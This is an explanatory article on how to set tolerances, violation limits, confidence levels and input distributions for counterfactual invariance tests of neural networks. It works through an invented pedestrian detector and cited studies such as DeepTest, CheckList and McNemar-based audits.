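# Tolerances and statistical confidence in invariance tests of neural network outputs

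## What an invariance test compares and what its pass criterion must state

In an invariance test of a neural network, an engineer changes one feature of an input that should make no difference, runs the network on both versions and compares the two outputs. The network might classify X-rays, score loan applications or detect people in front of a car. Its behaviour comes from many numerical parameters fitted to example data. Nobody has written down which features it may use, and these are hard to identify from the parameters, so engineers have to find out by experiment. Deciding whether the network has passed is harder than running the test, because the two outputs rarely match exactly and nobody can try every input.

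### Why a safety argument needs pairs

A developer putting a learned model into a car usually has to write a safety argument, a structured case that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. For ordinary software, much of that evidence refers to a specification. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues built such an argument for a pedestrian recogniser, and they note that a precise specification is often impossible for machine learning. One of the challenges they list is ensuring that the network attends to the relevant properties of its input "without becoming distracted by irrelevant features".

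A good result on a test set doesn't settle that. Burton and colleagues trained a small network on street images and masked the lower half of each pedestrian it had detected. Internal units that had responded to the lower body in at least 80% of the unmasked images responded in 25% or fewer of the masked ones. The network had learned to depend on legs, and counts of missed and false detections would not have revealed this. Legs are part of a person, but a network can also depend on features that aren't. If most people in the training images wear dark coats, it can score well by partly detecting dark coats, and then miss somebody in yellow. Here, an *attribute* is an input feature, such as clothing colour, that should not affect the output according to the specification.

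Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving, said that clothing colours can cause a system to miss pedestrians partly or entirely, for example when they blend into the background. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three production cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a dark crosswalk. Clothing colour had inconsistent effects, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the tests. Under 10 lux of street lighting, the Honda slowed by 9% for a mannequin in black and 95% for one in white. Under 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for black and 32% for white. The Subaru stopped for both colours.

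Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per condition, did no inferential statistics, and measured whole vehicles, including the brakes, rather than a network's output. Their results therefore make reliance on clothing plausible but don't show how often it occurs.

Another approach is to search existing data for groups of pedestrians that a network handles badly. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this for three pretrained models, and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups for two of them. This is only a correlation, since people in dark coats may also be the people whom the camera caught at night. An earlier paper, *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023), addressed this problem by matching. Using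 24,424 records of simulated pedestrians, it compared each pedestrian in one group only with the most similar one in the other, based on properties such as distance, visibility and size. Performance differed between the simulator's pedestrian figures, but the figure itself was the reason in only some cases. Matching cannot balance properties that are missing from the records.

A *counterfactual pair* removes the need for matching. It consists of an input and a copy in which only the attribute differs, for example two images of the same person in the same street, pose and light, wearing a grey coat in one and a red coat in the other. If the output changes, the coat caused the change, provided that the edit altered nothing else and the network's outputs are repeatable. Such data are not always available. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a simulator study of detection in bad weather,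 raised the question of how clothing affects detection scores but left it open because it lacked data on the same person in different clothes.

Software testers call the general method metamorphic testing. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022) explain in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* that the tester picks a transformation of the input and a relation that should then hold between the outputs. For example, a tester can check a sine function by replacing *x* with π − *x* and confirming that the two results agree. The tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either result, which avoids a lot of work when correct answers would otherwise come from human labelling.

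A detector that misses the pedestrian in both coats passes an invariance test on that pair, so the test can't replace an accuracy test. A stable output is also only indirect evidence of what the network relies on. Yuan and colleagues found that one classifier labelled a photograph "hummingbird" and kept the label after they rotated the image, although after the rotation it was relying on a flower with a similar outline.

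### Why "identical outputs" fails as a criterion

This example uses an invented pedestrian detector and illustrative numbers. The detector receives a camera image and outputs a score from 0 to 1, and the car treats any score of 0.5 or more as a pedestrian. A tester prepares counterfactual pairs in which only clothing colour changes, and wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such pairs produce an unacceptable change. The 1% is assumed here, but a real developer would derive it from a hazard target, the highest acceptable rate of a specified harmful event. Clothing colour is one of 50 attributes to test in the specification.

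*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines strict robustness as *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every *x*′ within a set distance of *x*. A pass criterion that required the detector's scores to be equal in this way would fail nearly every pair. The grey coat scores 0.912 and the red coat 0.909, though the car brakes identically in both cases. The scores differ because the new pixel values feed through every layer of arithmetic, and a number with many decimal places almost never stays exactly the same.

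Comparing decisions instead of scores removes most of that difficulty, but testing still can't show that every pair passes, because even ten thousand passed pairs leave the untried ones open. Formal verification, which proves a property mathematically for a whole region of inputs, can in principle cover the untried pairs. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, notes that complete verification of a common class of networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case effort grows extremely fast with network size. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons and add that the standard method needs full access to the network's weights, which an outside assessor often won't have. A proof also requires the region to be defined as a precise mathematical set, which a description such as "any pedestrian,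 in any coat, on any street" doesn't provide.

Even where a proof is feasible, its verdict can be too coarse. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the example of a single adversarial input, perhaps a one-pixel change, that invalidates an entire region, whether the failure is isolated or part of a large unsafe area. For most engineering purposes, that distinction is what matters. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) concludes that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold. Burton and colleagues similarly start with the claim that the model matches its specification on all inputs, then restrict it to inputs that meet stated assumptions, and finally require only that the guarantee hold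 with at least a stated probability.

### The four parts of a pass criterion

Once strict sameness is gone, something definite has to replace it. Let (*x*, *x*′) be a counterfactual pair and *f* the detector's score. The pair is a *violation* when

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| > *τ*,

where *τ* is the *tolerance*, the largest change within one pair that still counts as a pass. The *violation rate* *p* is the probability that a pair drawn from a stated distribution *D* is a violation. The detector passes if the test shows, at a stated *confidence level*, that *p* is no higher than the *violation limit* *L*.

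A pass criterion must state the tolerance, the violation limit, the confidence level and the input distribution. If any of these is missing, readers can't interpret the result. For example, "Clothing colour changed the output in fewer than 1% of cases" means little unless readers know how large a change had to be to count and whether the test used 50 pairs or 5,000.

The distribution is the easiest of the four to forget. Suppose five in six of the detector's encounters happen in daylight, with a violation rate of 0.2%, and one in six at dusk, with a rate of 5%. The overall rate is 1%. A tester who makes pairs only from daylight images will measure a rate near 0.2% and report that the detector passes easily. Burton and colleagues therefore treat the representativeness of the test sample as a claim that needs its own evidence.

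The closest formal precedent is PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues. Its inputs are a property of the network's outputs, a threshold for how often that property may hold, a permitted probability of a wrong verdict, a distribution to sample from, and a narrow band just above the threshold within which either verdict is acceptable. The band is necessary because a finite sample can't distinguish a rate of 10% from one slightly higher. Even with a band, the straightforward estimation method takes over 55 million samples when the threshold is 10%, the band is 0.1 percentage points wide, and the permitted chance of error is 1%.

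All of these values have to be fixed before the test, because a tester who picks the tolerance after seeing the largest change in the data can pass any detector. In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposed certification procedure, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before any measurement. They regard the acceptable failure probability as a value judgement that engineering alone can't supply. They also report that no major regulatory framework, including the EU AI Act, has yet stated acceptable risk as a number.

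### Two ways to pose the question

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that stands until the data make it implausible. The *power* of the test is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is wrong. *False acceptance* means passing a detector whose violation rate is above the limit, and *false rejection* means failing one that meets the limit. An *upper confidence bound* is calculated from the data by a method whose result would be at or above the true violation rate in at least a stated share of many repeated tests. That share is the confidence level, here 95%.

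What the test can show then depends on which claim is the null hypothesis. A *difference test*, the familiar significance test, assumes invariance until the data contradict it. It produces a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. A low p-value is evidence against invariance, but a high one does not establish it because, as *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) explains, failing to disprove the null hypothesis is different from proving it.

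The invented detector shows how lenient this can be. Suppose the tester runs 20 pairs and counts only *flips*, violations in which the decision changes between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The usual difference test for paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would produce. Suppose five of the 20 pairs flip, all from detected to missed. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all five flips going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, about 6%, which is above the conventional 5% cut-off. The tester would therefore report no significant difference, even though the detector stopped detecting a quarter of the pedestrians when their coats changed.

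Now let all 20 pairs come out clean. The difference test again finds nothing, and this time the result looks like real reassurance. But if the true violation rate is *p* and the pairs are independent draws, the chance of 20 clean pairs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. For a detector at 5%, five times the limit, that chance is 36%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run becomes a one-in-twenty event:

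(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

Twenty flawless pairs are therefore compatible with a violation rate of nearly 14%.

A *demonstration test* starts from the assumption that the violation rate exceeds the limit, and the detector passes only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is 1% or lower. On the same 20 clean pairs the bound is 14%, so the detector fails. The test's 5% error rate caps the chance of false acceptance, which could put a bad detector on the road. In a difference test, the 5% instead caps the chance of wrongly failing an invariant detector, and the chance of false acceptance depends on how much data the tester collects.

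Statisticians developed the same reversal for averages under the name of equivalence testing, which *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) describes as moving the burden of proof onto whoever claims that there is no relevant difference. Adding a tolerance to a difference test doesn't achieve this. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) finds that tests whose null hypothesis is "close enough" are as unfit for concluding that a deviation is absent as tests whose null hypothesis is "identical", because closeness is still the starting assumption.

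More data also have opposite effects on the two tests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with over eleven thousand paired trials, an effect far too small to matter will still register as a difference. A difference test on a large sample can therefore fail a detector for a trivial change that a test on a smaller sample would have missed. In a demonstration test, the extra pairs tighten the bound, so a detector that really is within the limit becomes more likely to pass.

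The drawback is that a small demonstration test has little or no chance of passing. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, revisited an earlier comparison of two training methods whose average scores had differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two training runs per method, the study had failed to show that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. In their simulations, its chance of success was about 3%, and an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal. With only 20 pairs, the hypothetical tester cannot bring the bound down to 1% whatever the result. Even a perfectly invariant detector would fail, so failing would not be evidence against the detector. The tester can still report the bound itself, a violation rate below 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering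 it to 1% would take about 300 pairs with no violations.

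## Tolerances on a single input: bounded output change and label stability

A pass criterion needs a rule that decides whether a given counterfactual pair is a violation. Bounded output change limits how far the network's score may move between the two inputs. Label stability ignores the score and requires the final decision to stay the same. The two rules often disagree about the same pair. (Comparing average scores, or whole distributions of scores, is a separate approach that gives no verdict on individual pairs.)

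### Bounded output change

In its general form, the rule is

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *τ*,

where *d* is some measure of distance between outputs. For the pedestrian detector's single score, *d* is the absolute difference. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used this inequality to define fairness for a classifier of online comments. A baseline model of theirs rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely, so one word moved the score by 0.96.

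Under their definition, a classifier passes only if every counterfactual of every input stays within the tolerance. In their experiments, they reported a weaker measure, the average absolute gap across pairs. An average is easy to estimate, but it doesn't show how the gaps are distributed. An average gap of 0.01 could mean that the outputs differ by 0.01 in every pair, which is harmless in most applications, or that they differ by 0.5 in one pair out of fifty and are identical in the rest. A violation rate with a stated tolerance distinguishes these cases.

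Garg and colleagues also warn that some pairs shouldn't receive equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. The tester should exclude such pairs beforehand rather than widen the tolerance to accommodate them, because a wider tolerance would also allow changes in pairs where the edit is irrelevant. In the clothing test, the tester might have to exclude a pair that swaps a dark jacket for a road worker's high-visibility vest, if the specification requires the car to treat road workers differently.

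An *absolute* tolerance is the same size everywhere. A *relative* tolerance grows with the output:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *r* · max(|*f*(*x*)|, |*f*(*x*′)|).

A relative tolerance suits a quantity such as the estimated distance to a pedestrian, where a difference of half a metre matters at 5 metres but hardly at all at 80. It is a poor fit for a detection score. With *r* = 5%, a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 is a violation, though both scores are far too low to count as a detection, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.91 passes. A purely relative tolerance also approaches zero as the outputs do, so numerical software usually adds an absolute allowance. The relative part is often a percentage of one reference value, but a counterfactual pair has no natural reference. If the tester took the percentage from the first image only, the verdict could depend on which coat's image came first. Taking the percentage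 of the larger output avoids this.

A tolerance such as 0.1 also needs a stated scale. Many networks compute an unbounded number, the *logit*, and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.59 and moving from 0.90 to 0.99 both change the score by 0.09, but the first changes the logit by about 0.36 and the second by about 2.4. Garg and colleagues measured their gaps on the final score, although the training penalty they used to reduce those gaps acted on the logits.

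### Boxes and text

The invented detector outputs one score per image. Real detectors usually output a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so the tester first has to match the boxes in one image to those in the other. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, faced this matching problem with a robot that finds screws in used laptops. For each real screw, they took the predicted box of the right class that overlapped it most, and recorded zero if no such box existed. They measured overlap by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

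They then added faint patches of colour to the images and, where the detection stayed correct, counted separately how often confidence and IoU changed by more than 0.05. One model exceeded the confidence tolerance in 17.8% of these cases and the IoU tolerance in 10.5%. For another, the figures were 9.8% and 17.5%. Which model is more stable therefore depends on the output being tested, and a combined pass mark would hide this difference. The size of the tolerance mattered even more. From their counts, the first model's share of confidence violations would have been 65% with a tolerance of 0.01 and 7% with a tolerance of 0.10. These figures don't estimate the violation rate in normal use, because a search algorithm chose the colour patches to damage detections.

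Isaku and colleagues compared each predicted box with a hand-drawn one and then subtracted the two IoU values. In an invariance test, this difference can be zero even when the predicted box has moved. Suppose the correct box is 10 units wide, and the predicted box is one unit too far left for the grey coat and one unit too far right for the red coat. Each prediction has an IoU of 0.82 with the correct box, so the difference is zero, but the two predictions have an IoU of only 0.67 with each other. Changing the coat doesn't move the person, so the tester can compare the predictions directly, using 1 − IoU as the distance, without drawing any boxes by hand.

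When outputs are free text, the distance measure itself can cause errors, and no choice of tolerance fixes a measure that puts equivalent answers far apart. *Cosine similarity*, for example, turns each of two texts into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) traced 31% of its false alarms in question answering to this comparison.

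### DeepTest and tolerances based on the model's own error

Another way to set the tolerance is to derive it from the mistakes that the network already makes. The best-known early example is *DeepTest*, by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. All three had placed well in a public competition. The testers changed the brightness, blurred, shifted or slightly rotated the images, or added artificial rain and fog, and expected the steering angle to stay about the same. Requiring identical angles would have produced many false alarms, since there is usually a range of safe angles. Their rule was

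(*θ̂* − *θ*ₜ)² ≤ *λ* · MSE,

where *θ̂* is the human-labelled angle, *θ*ₜ is the network's angle on the transformed image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and *λ* is a multiplier that the tester picks. Across the three networks, the number of violations depended on *λ* as follows.

| *λ* | Simple transformations (*ε* = 0.03) | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
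| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

The networks and the images are the same in every row. Because the rule squares the error, going from *λ* = 1 to *λ* = 10 widens the permitted error only by a factor of about 3.2. With that change, the simple transformations go from causing the most violations to causing almost none, while fog still causes nearly a third as many as before. A developer who used these numbers to decide what to fix first would choose differently depending on *λ*.

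Tian and colleagues used *λ* = 5 for their main results. They present *λ* as a way to balance false alarms against missed faults, and don't derive it from how far a car can safely deviate. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, representing 25 degrees of steering either way. If the published errors are on that scale, the allowance looks generous, because a network with an MSE of 0.06 could be wrong by √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees, without a violation.

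The other parameter, *ε*, determines which transformations the test includes. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so a changed output isn't evidence of a fault. Tian and colleagues therefore kept a simple transformation only if the network's MSE on the transformed images was within *ε* of its MSE on the originals. At *λ* = 5, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the count from 95 to 641.

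This filter uses the network under test to judge whether the test is fair. If a harmless transformation badly confuses the network, the network's error rises and the filter discards the transformation because of it. Tian and colleagues exempted rain and fog from the filter, reasoning that weather shouldn't change the correct angle. In one of their later experiments, fog raised one network's MSE from 0.10 to 0.18, so a filter with *ε* = 0.03 would have removed it. Likewise, the decision that clothing colour is irrelevant should come from the specification, and people should check the edited images without seeing the detector's scores.

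Tian and colleagues also inspected the 6,339 violations reported at *λ* = 5 and judged 130 of them to be false alarms. Simple transformations produced 330 of the violations, of which they judged 27, or about 8%, to be false alarms. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. They didn't inspect the roughly 23,000 simple cases that *λ* = 1 would have flagged and *λ* = 5 let through, so the check gives no estimate of how many real faults the looser tolerance missed.

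The rule has two further problems as an invariance test, both because it compares the new output with the human label rather than the original output. It can report a violation when the network gives the same badly wrong angle for both images, even though the output hasn't changed. It can also pass a network whose angle moves from the left of the label to the right.

The other problem is that a less accurate model gets a looser tolerance. The three networks had MSEs of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, so *λ* = 5 allowed squared errors of up to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50. A squared error of 0.4 was therefore a violation for the two more accurate networks but a pass for the least accurate, Epoch. Epoch also had the fewest reported violations, 393 in total against 1,092 and 4,854 for the others. Its looser tolerance may not fully explain this, since the networks differ in other ways, but the counts can't be used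 to rank them. A developer who lowers a network's average error also tightens its tolerance, so cases that used to pass may start to fail. A tolerance fixed in degrees, based on the vehicle's requirements, would not change with the network's accuracy.

### Choosing the tolerance

Software testers have since studied the choice of tolerance as a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves that tightening the tolerance can only shrink the set of missed faults and enlarge the set of correct programs that the test flags. Both results follow from comparing a number with a threshold, so no choice of tolerance removes the trade-off. *NOETHER* (2026) reports the same pattern in practice, where detections and false alarms both rose as the tolerance fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

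*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) measured the tradeoff between catching faults and raising false alarms in GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on graphics chips. The researchers planted faults in correct kernels and recorded how many each tolerance caught. For one library of kernels, a tolerance with at most 1% false alarms could catch 36 of 44 planted faults, and catching 41 meant accepting 18% false alarms. For another library, some tolerances caught 52 of 53 faults with no false alarms, but choosing them required full knowledge of the correct runs and the planted faults. When the researchers calibrated tolerances on separate inputs beforehand, as a developer would have to, several variants produced false alarms on 23% to 54% of correct runs. A tolerance tuned and evaluated on the same data will therefore look much better than it is.

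The tester could also plant a fault in the clothing test by training a copy of the detector on images in which pedestrians nearly always wear dark coats, so that it learns to rely on the coats. If the copy then fails at the proposed tolerance on a separate set of pairs, the tolerance is tight enough to catch a strong dependence on colour. This check wouldn't show how large a change in the score is harmful, because that depends on what the car does with the score.

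Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the score feeds a tracker, which combines several camera frames before the car brakes. If the developer's simulations show that changing the score by up to 0.1 makes no relevant difference to braking, the developer can justify setting *τ* = 0.1. Isaku and colleagues similarly leave the threshold to domain experts and expect it to be stricter in safety-critical uses. A developer could also base *τ* on the variation between repeated runs on the same input, which sets a lower limit, or on the size of change that people can perceive.

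Whatever the justification for a tolerance, the tester can fix it in advance and then recompute the verdicts at other values to see how much they depend on it. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) did this for neural networks that approximate calculations about electricity grids. Out of 204 combinations of a model and a relation that its outputs should satisfy, 140 failed at the chosen threshold of 10⁻⁶, and 118 still failed at 10⁻³. Most of these failures are too large for the exact threshold to matter, unlike with DeepTest's simple transformations. The paper notes that its threshold was not calibrated to each model's numerical noise, so cases near the threshold can't be attributed to any particular cause.

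### Label stability

The label *y*(*x*) is 1 if the detector decides "pedestrian" and 0 otherwise. Label stability requires *y*(*x*) = *y*(*x*′), so every change of decision is a violation, however little the score changes. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs (*x*, *x*′) for which the decision changes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) popularized this kind of test in language processing through CheckList, a method and software tool adapted from metamorphic testing. The paper named one of CheckList's three test types the *invariance test* and applied it to models that classify the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another should not change the predicted sentiment, but Google's commercial model failed in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Adding a random web address or user name made Amazon's model fail in 24.8% of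 cases.

These failure rates exclude some label changes. According to a footnote, a model failed only if its prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The extra condition makes sense for sentiment, because many tweets are ambiguous and a model may reasonably score them near the boundary between two labels. For two of their models, Ribeiro and colleagues treated probabilities between one third and two thirds as neutral. A move from 0.32 to 0.35 then changes the label from negative to neutral, and few users would call that a bug. The same condition would be dangerous in the pedestrian detector, because a score that falls from 0.54 to 0.46 would pass even though the car has stopped treating the person as a pedestrian.

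A network is also more likely to keep the same label by chance when there are few labels. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a network that can no longer detect the animal in a picture and picks at random between "cat" and "dog" still has a 50% chance of giving the right label. Random guessing between two equally likely labels would produce a flip rate of 50%, so even a rate of 10% is far from small.

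### When a bounded change guarantees a stable label

The two criteria are linked by a simple argument. Suppose a network gives each class a score *s*, and predicts the class with the highest one. Class *a* wins on input *x* and leads every other class *b* by more than 2*t*. If no score moves by more than *t* between *x* and *x*′, then

*s*ₐ(*x*′) ≥ *s*ₐ(*x*) − *t* > *s*_b(*x*) + *t* ≥ *s*_b(*x*′).

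Suppose class *a* has the highest score on *x*, and no class's score changes by more than *t* between *x* and *x*′. If *a* leads every other class by more than 2*t* on *x*, it still has the highest score on *x*′, so the label stays the same. The factor of 2 is necessary because *a*'s score can fall by *t* while another class's score rises by *t*. For example, with scores of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, the lead is 0.08. If each score can change by 0.05, the top two can become 0.45 and 0.47, which changes the label.

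With one score and a fixed threshold, only one number moves, so it is enough for the score to start more than *t* away from the threshold. With *τ* = 0.1, a pair that begins above 0.6 or below 0.4 and stays within the tolerance keeps its decision. Decisions can change without a violation of the score tolerance only if the first score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This gives a bound on how often decisions change:

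P(decision changes) ≤ P(score moves by more than *τ*) + P(0.4 ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ 0.6).

If 1% of pairs exceed the tolerance and 0.7% of first images score between 0.4 and 0.6, at most 1.7% of decisions change. A tester who has run only the score test can therefore limit how many decisions could have changed, but the limit is useful only if few scores lie near the threshold. Otherwise, the tester should count changed decisions directly.

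A stable label puts almost no limit on how far the score moved, so the argument doesn't work in reverse. The argument also doesn't extend by itself to untested pairs, because covering those would again require formal verification.

### What each criterion misses

Four invented pairs show how the verdicts differ when *τ* = 0.1. The last column uses the combined condition of Ribeiro and colleagues.

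| Score, grey coat | Score, red coat | Bounded change | Label stability | Both conditions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.912 | 0.909 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | violation | pass | pass |
| 0.503 | 0.498 | pass | violation | pass |
| 0.81 | 0.34 | violation | violation | violation |

In the second row, the red coat removes most of the detector's safety margin, but a count of flips leaves this out because the label stays the same. If the pedestrian were also partly hidden, the score might have started at 0.80, and a similar drop would have caused a miss. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of language models in medical allocation, reports a real example of large shifts with few flips. It measured how facts about two people, such as whether one is a caregiver, changed a model's probability of choosing one of them. For caregiver status, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest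 average shift in the whole comparison but a flip rate of only 0.19, against 0.81 for GPT-5-mini. In some conditions, its probabilities started so far below 0.5 that even a large increase didn't raise them above it.

The third row shows the opposite case, where the output changes by only 0.005 but the car brakes for one coat and not for the other. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) edited synthetic faces, for example by adding make-up or making the person look younger, and recorded how a smile-detection network responded. For faces that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, the average change in the decision was much larger than the average change in the score.

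Sometimes the threshold depends on the other inputs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) deals with software that ranks job applicants, and counts a flip when an altered version of an application enters or leaves the top *K*. If several applicants have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in score can move one of them past the others, so the size of the change needed for a flip depends on who else applied.

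For the pedestrian detector, the choice depends on what uses the output. If the car acts on each decision and discards the score, only the flips matter. If a tracker uses the score, large changes within one label matter as well. Recording the scores is useful in either case. If the manufacturer later raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the pair in the second row becomes a flip, and a tester who kept only the decisions would have to rerun every test. A cautious developer could count a pair as a violation if *either* condition fails, which would make three of the four pairs in the table violations instead of one.

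### Flip rate and net shift

Labels can flip in two directions, and adding the two counts gives a very different result from subtracting one from the other. Suppose the tester runs 10,000 pairs with these results.

| | Detected in red | Missed in red |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected in grey** | 9,200 | 300 |
| **Missed in grey** | 300 | 200 |

The flip rate is (300 + 300) / 10,000 = 6%, because changing the coat colour changes the outcome for 600 pedestrians. The *net shift* is (300 − 300) / 10,000 = 0. The detector finds 9,500 pedestrians in grey and 9,500 in red, so a comparison of detection rates by coat colour would find no difference.

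McNemar's test ignores the pairs in which the decision stayed the same and, as in the earlier example with 20 pairs, asks only whether the flips lean in one direction. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are few flips, as in that example, testers calculate the p-value exactly instead. Here the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1, the least significant result possible. If the 600 flips had split 325 to 275, the statistic would have been about 4.2 and the result significant, although the flip rate would still have been 6% and the net shift only 0.5%.

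McNemar's test checks whether flips favour one direction, not how often they occur, so it can also give a significant result when the flip rate is within the limit. If only ten of the 10,000 pairs flip and all ten go from detected to missed, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, which is strong evidence that colour has a systematic effect. But the flip rate is only 0.1%, far below the tester's 1% limit, so the same data would support a pass.

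Balanced flips are quite plausible for clothing. A grey coat is hard to see against concrete and a red one against brick, so a change from grey to red helps in some streets and hurts in others. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on audits of medical language models, simulated a similar situation, in which an effect kept its size but alternated in direction from case to case. McNemar's test had almost no power to detect it. The paper also notes that a flip count has the opposite weakness, since it is the same whether every flip favours one group or the flips split evenly.

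Researchers who look for social bias often want the signed measure because it shows the direction of a change, such as whether an edit to hair colour makes a classifier call people attractive more often. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) uses a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the edit always changes the label to the positive class and −1 means that it always changes the label to the negative class. Denton and colleagues also average signed changes, because they are looking for systematic bias, and mention the average absolute change as a useful alternative.

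Each flip means that the car's detector would find a person in a coat of one colour and miss the same person in the other. Every flip therefore involves a missed pedestrian, even if the flips in the two directions balance. This makes the flip rate the number to compare with the violation limit. The net shift is useful afterwards to show which colour does worse overall.

It also helps to report changes in each direction separately, as a share of the cases in which they could have occurred. Denton and colleagues did this for smiles, and *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did it for moral choices, explicitly because individual changes might cancel out in the totals. In the table above, the change from grey to red loses 300 of the 9,500 pedestrians the detector had found, about 3%, and gains 300 of the 500 it had missed, or 60%. The detector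 could apparently have found most of the pedestrians it missed in grey, so those 300 images are a good place for a developer to start looking for the cause.

The job-applicant study has this mismatch between measure and test. It reports a flip rate that adds both directions, with a confidence interval, but uses McNemar's test for significance. An audit designed this way could find that an edit moved a large share of applicants on or off the shortlist and still label the result "not significant", because as many moved up as down. The confidence interval, rather than McNemar's test, shows whether the flip rate is within the limit. For 600 flips in 10,000 independent pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 6.4%, so the detector fails its 1% limit by a wide margin.

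## Testing whether score distributions are equivalent

The weakest of the usual relaxations requires only that the overall distribution of scores not shift by more than a set amount. The two scores in any single counterfactual pair may differ by any amount. To apply it to the pedestrian detector, a tester compares the distribution of scores for grey coats with the distribution for red coats.

### What a comparison of groups can hide

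The simplest test compares only average scores. Suppose every pedestrian scores 0.6 in grey, while in red half score 0.2 and half score 1.0. Both averages are 0.6, but the car detects everyone in grey and only half in red.

Comparing the *marginal distributions* would reveal this problem, but it can miss large changes in individual scores. A marginal distribution records how often each score occurs for one coat, but not which grey and red scores belong to the same pedestrian. Suppose half of the pedestrians go from 0.2 in grey to 0.8 in red, and the other half go from 0.8 to 0.2. For both coats, half of the scores are 0.2 and half are 0.8, so the distributions match even though every score has moved by 0.6 and every decision has flipped.

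Real shifts can partly cancel in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of language models score the same research proposals. The newer Gemma model was stricter by only 0.11 standard deviations on average. When they split the proposals into thirds by human reviewers' scores, the newer model was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. Similarly, in Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two training methods, the average difference over five test sets was below their margin of 0.01, but the differences on two of the sets were +0.028 and −0.012.

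Individual changes that cancel out don't matter if the claim is only about a group. The claim that the detector finds people in red as often as people in grey compares two detection rates, so it stays true if some pedestrians go from detected to missed and equally many go from missed to detected. The same applies to a claim that an insurer's pricing model charges two groups the same on average.

Matching distributions can also support a claim about calibration. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the images that score 0.8 contain a pedestrian. Calibration depends on how many images with and without a pedestrian receive each score. Changing pedestrians' coats doesn't affect images without pedestrians, so if the scores of images with pedestrians keep the same distribution, calibration stays the same. In other applications, the tester has to compare the distributions separately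 for each correct answer. Otherwise, a loan model could swap the scores of people who repay and people who default, which would ruin its calibration without changing the overall distribution.

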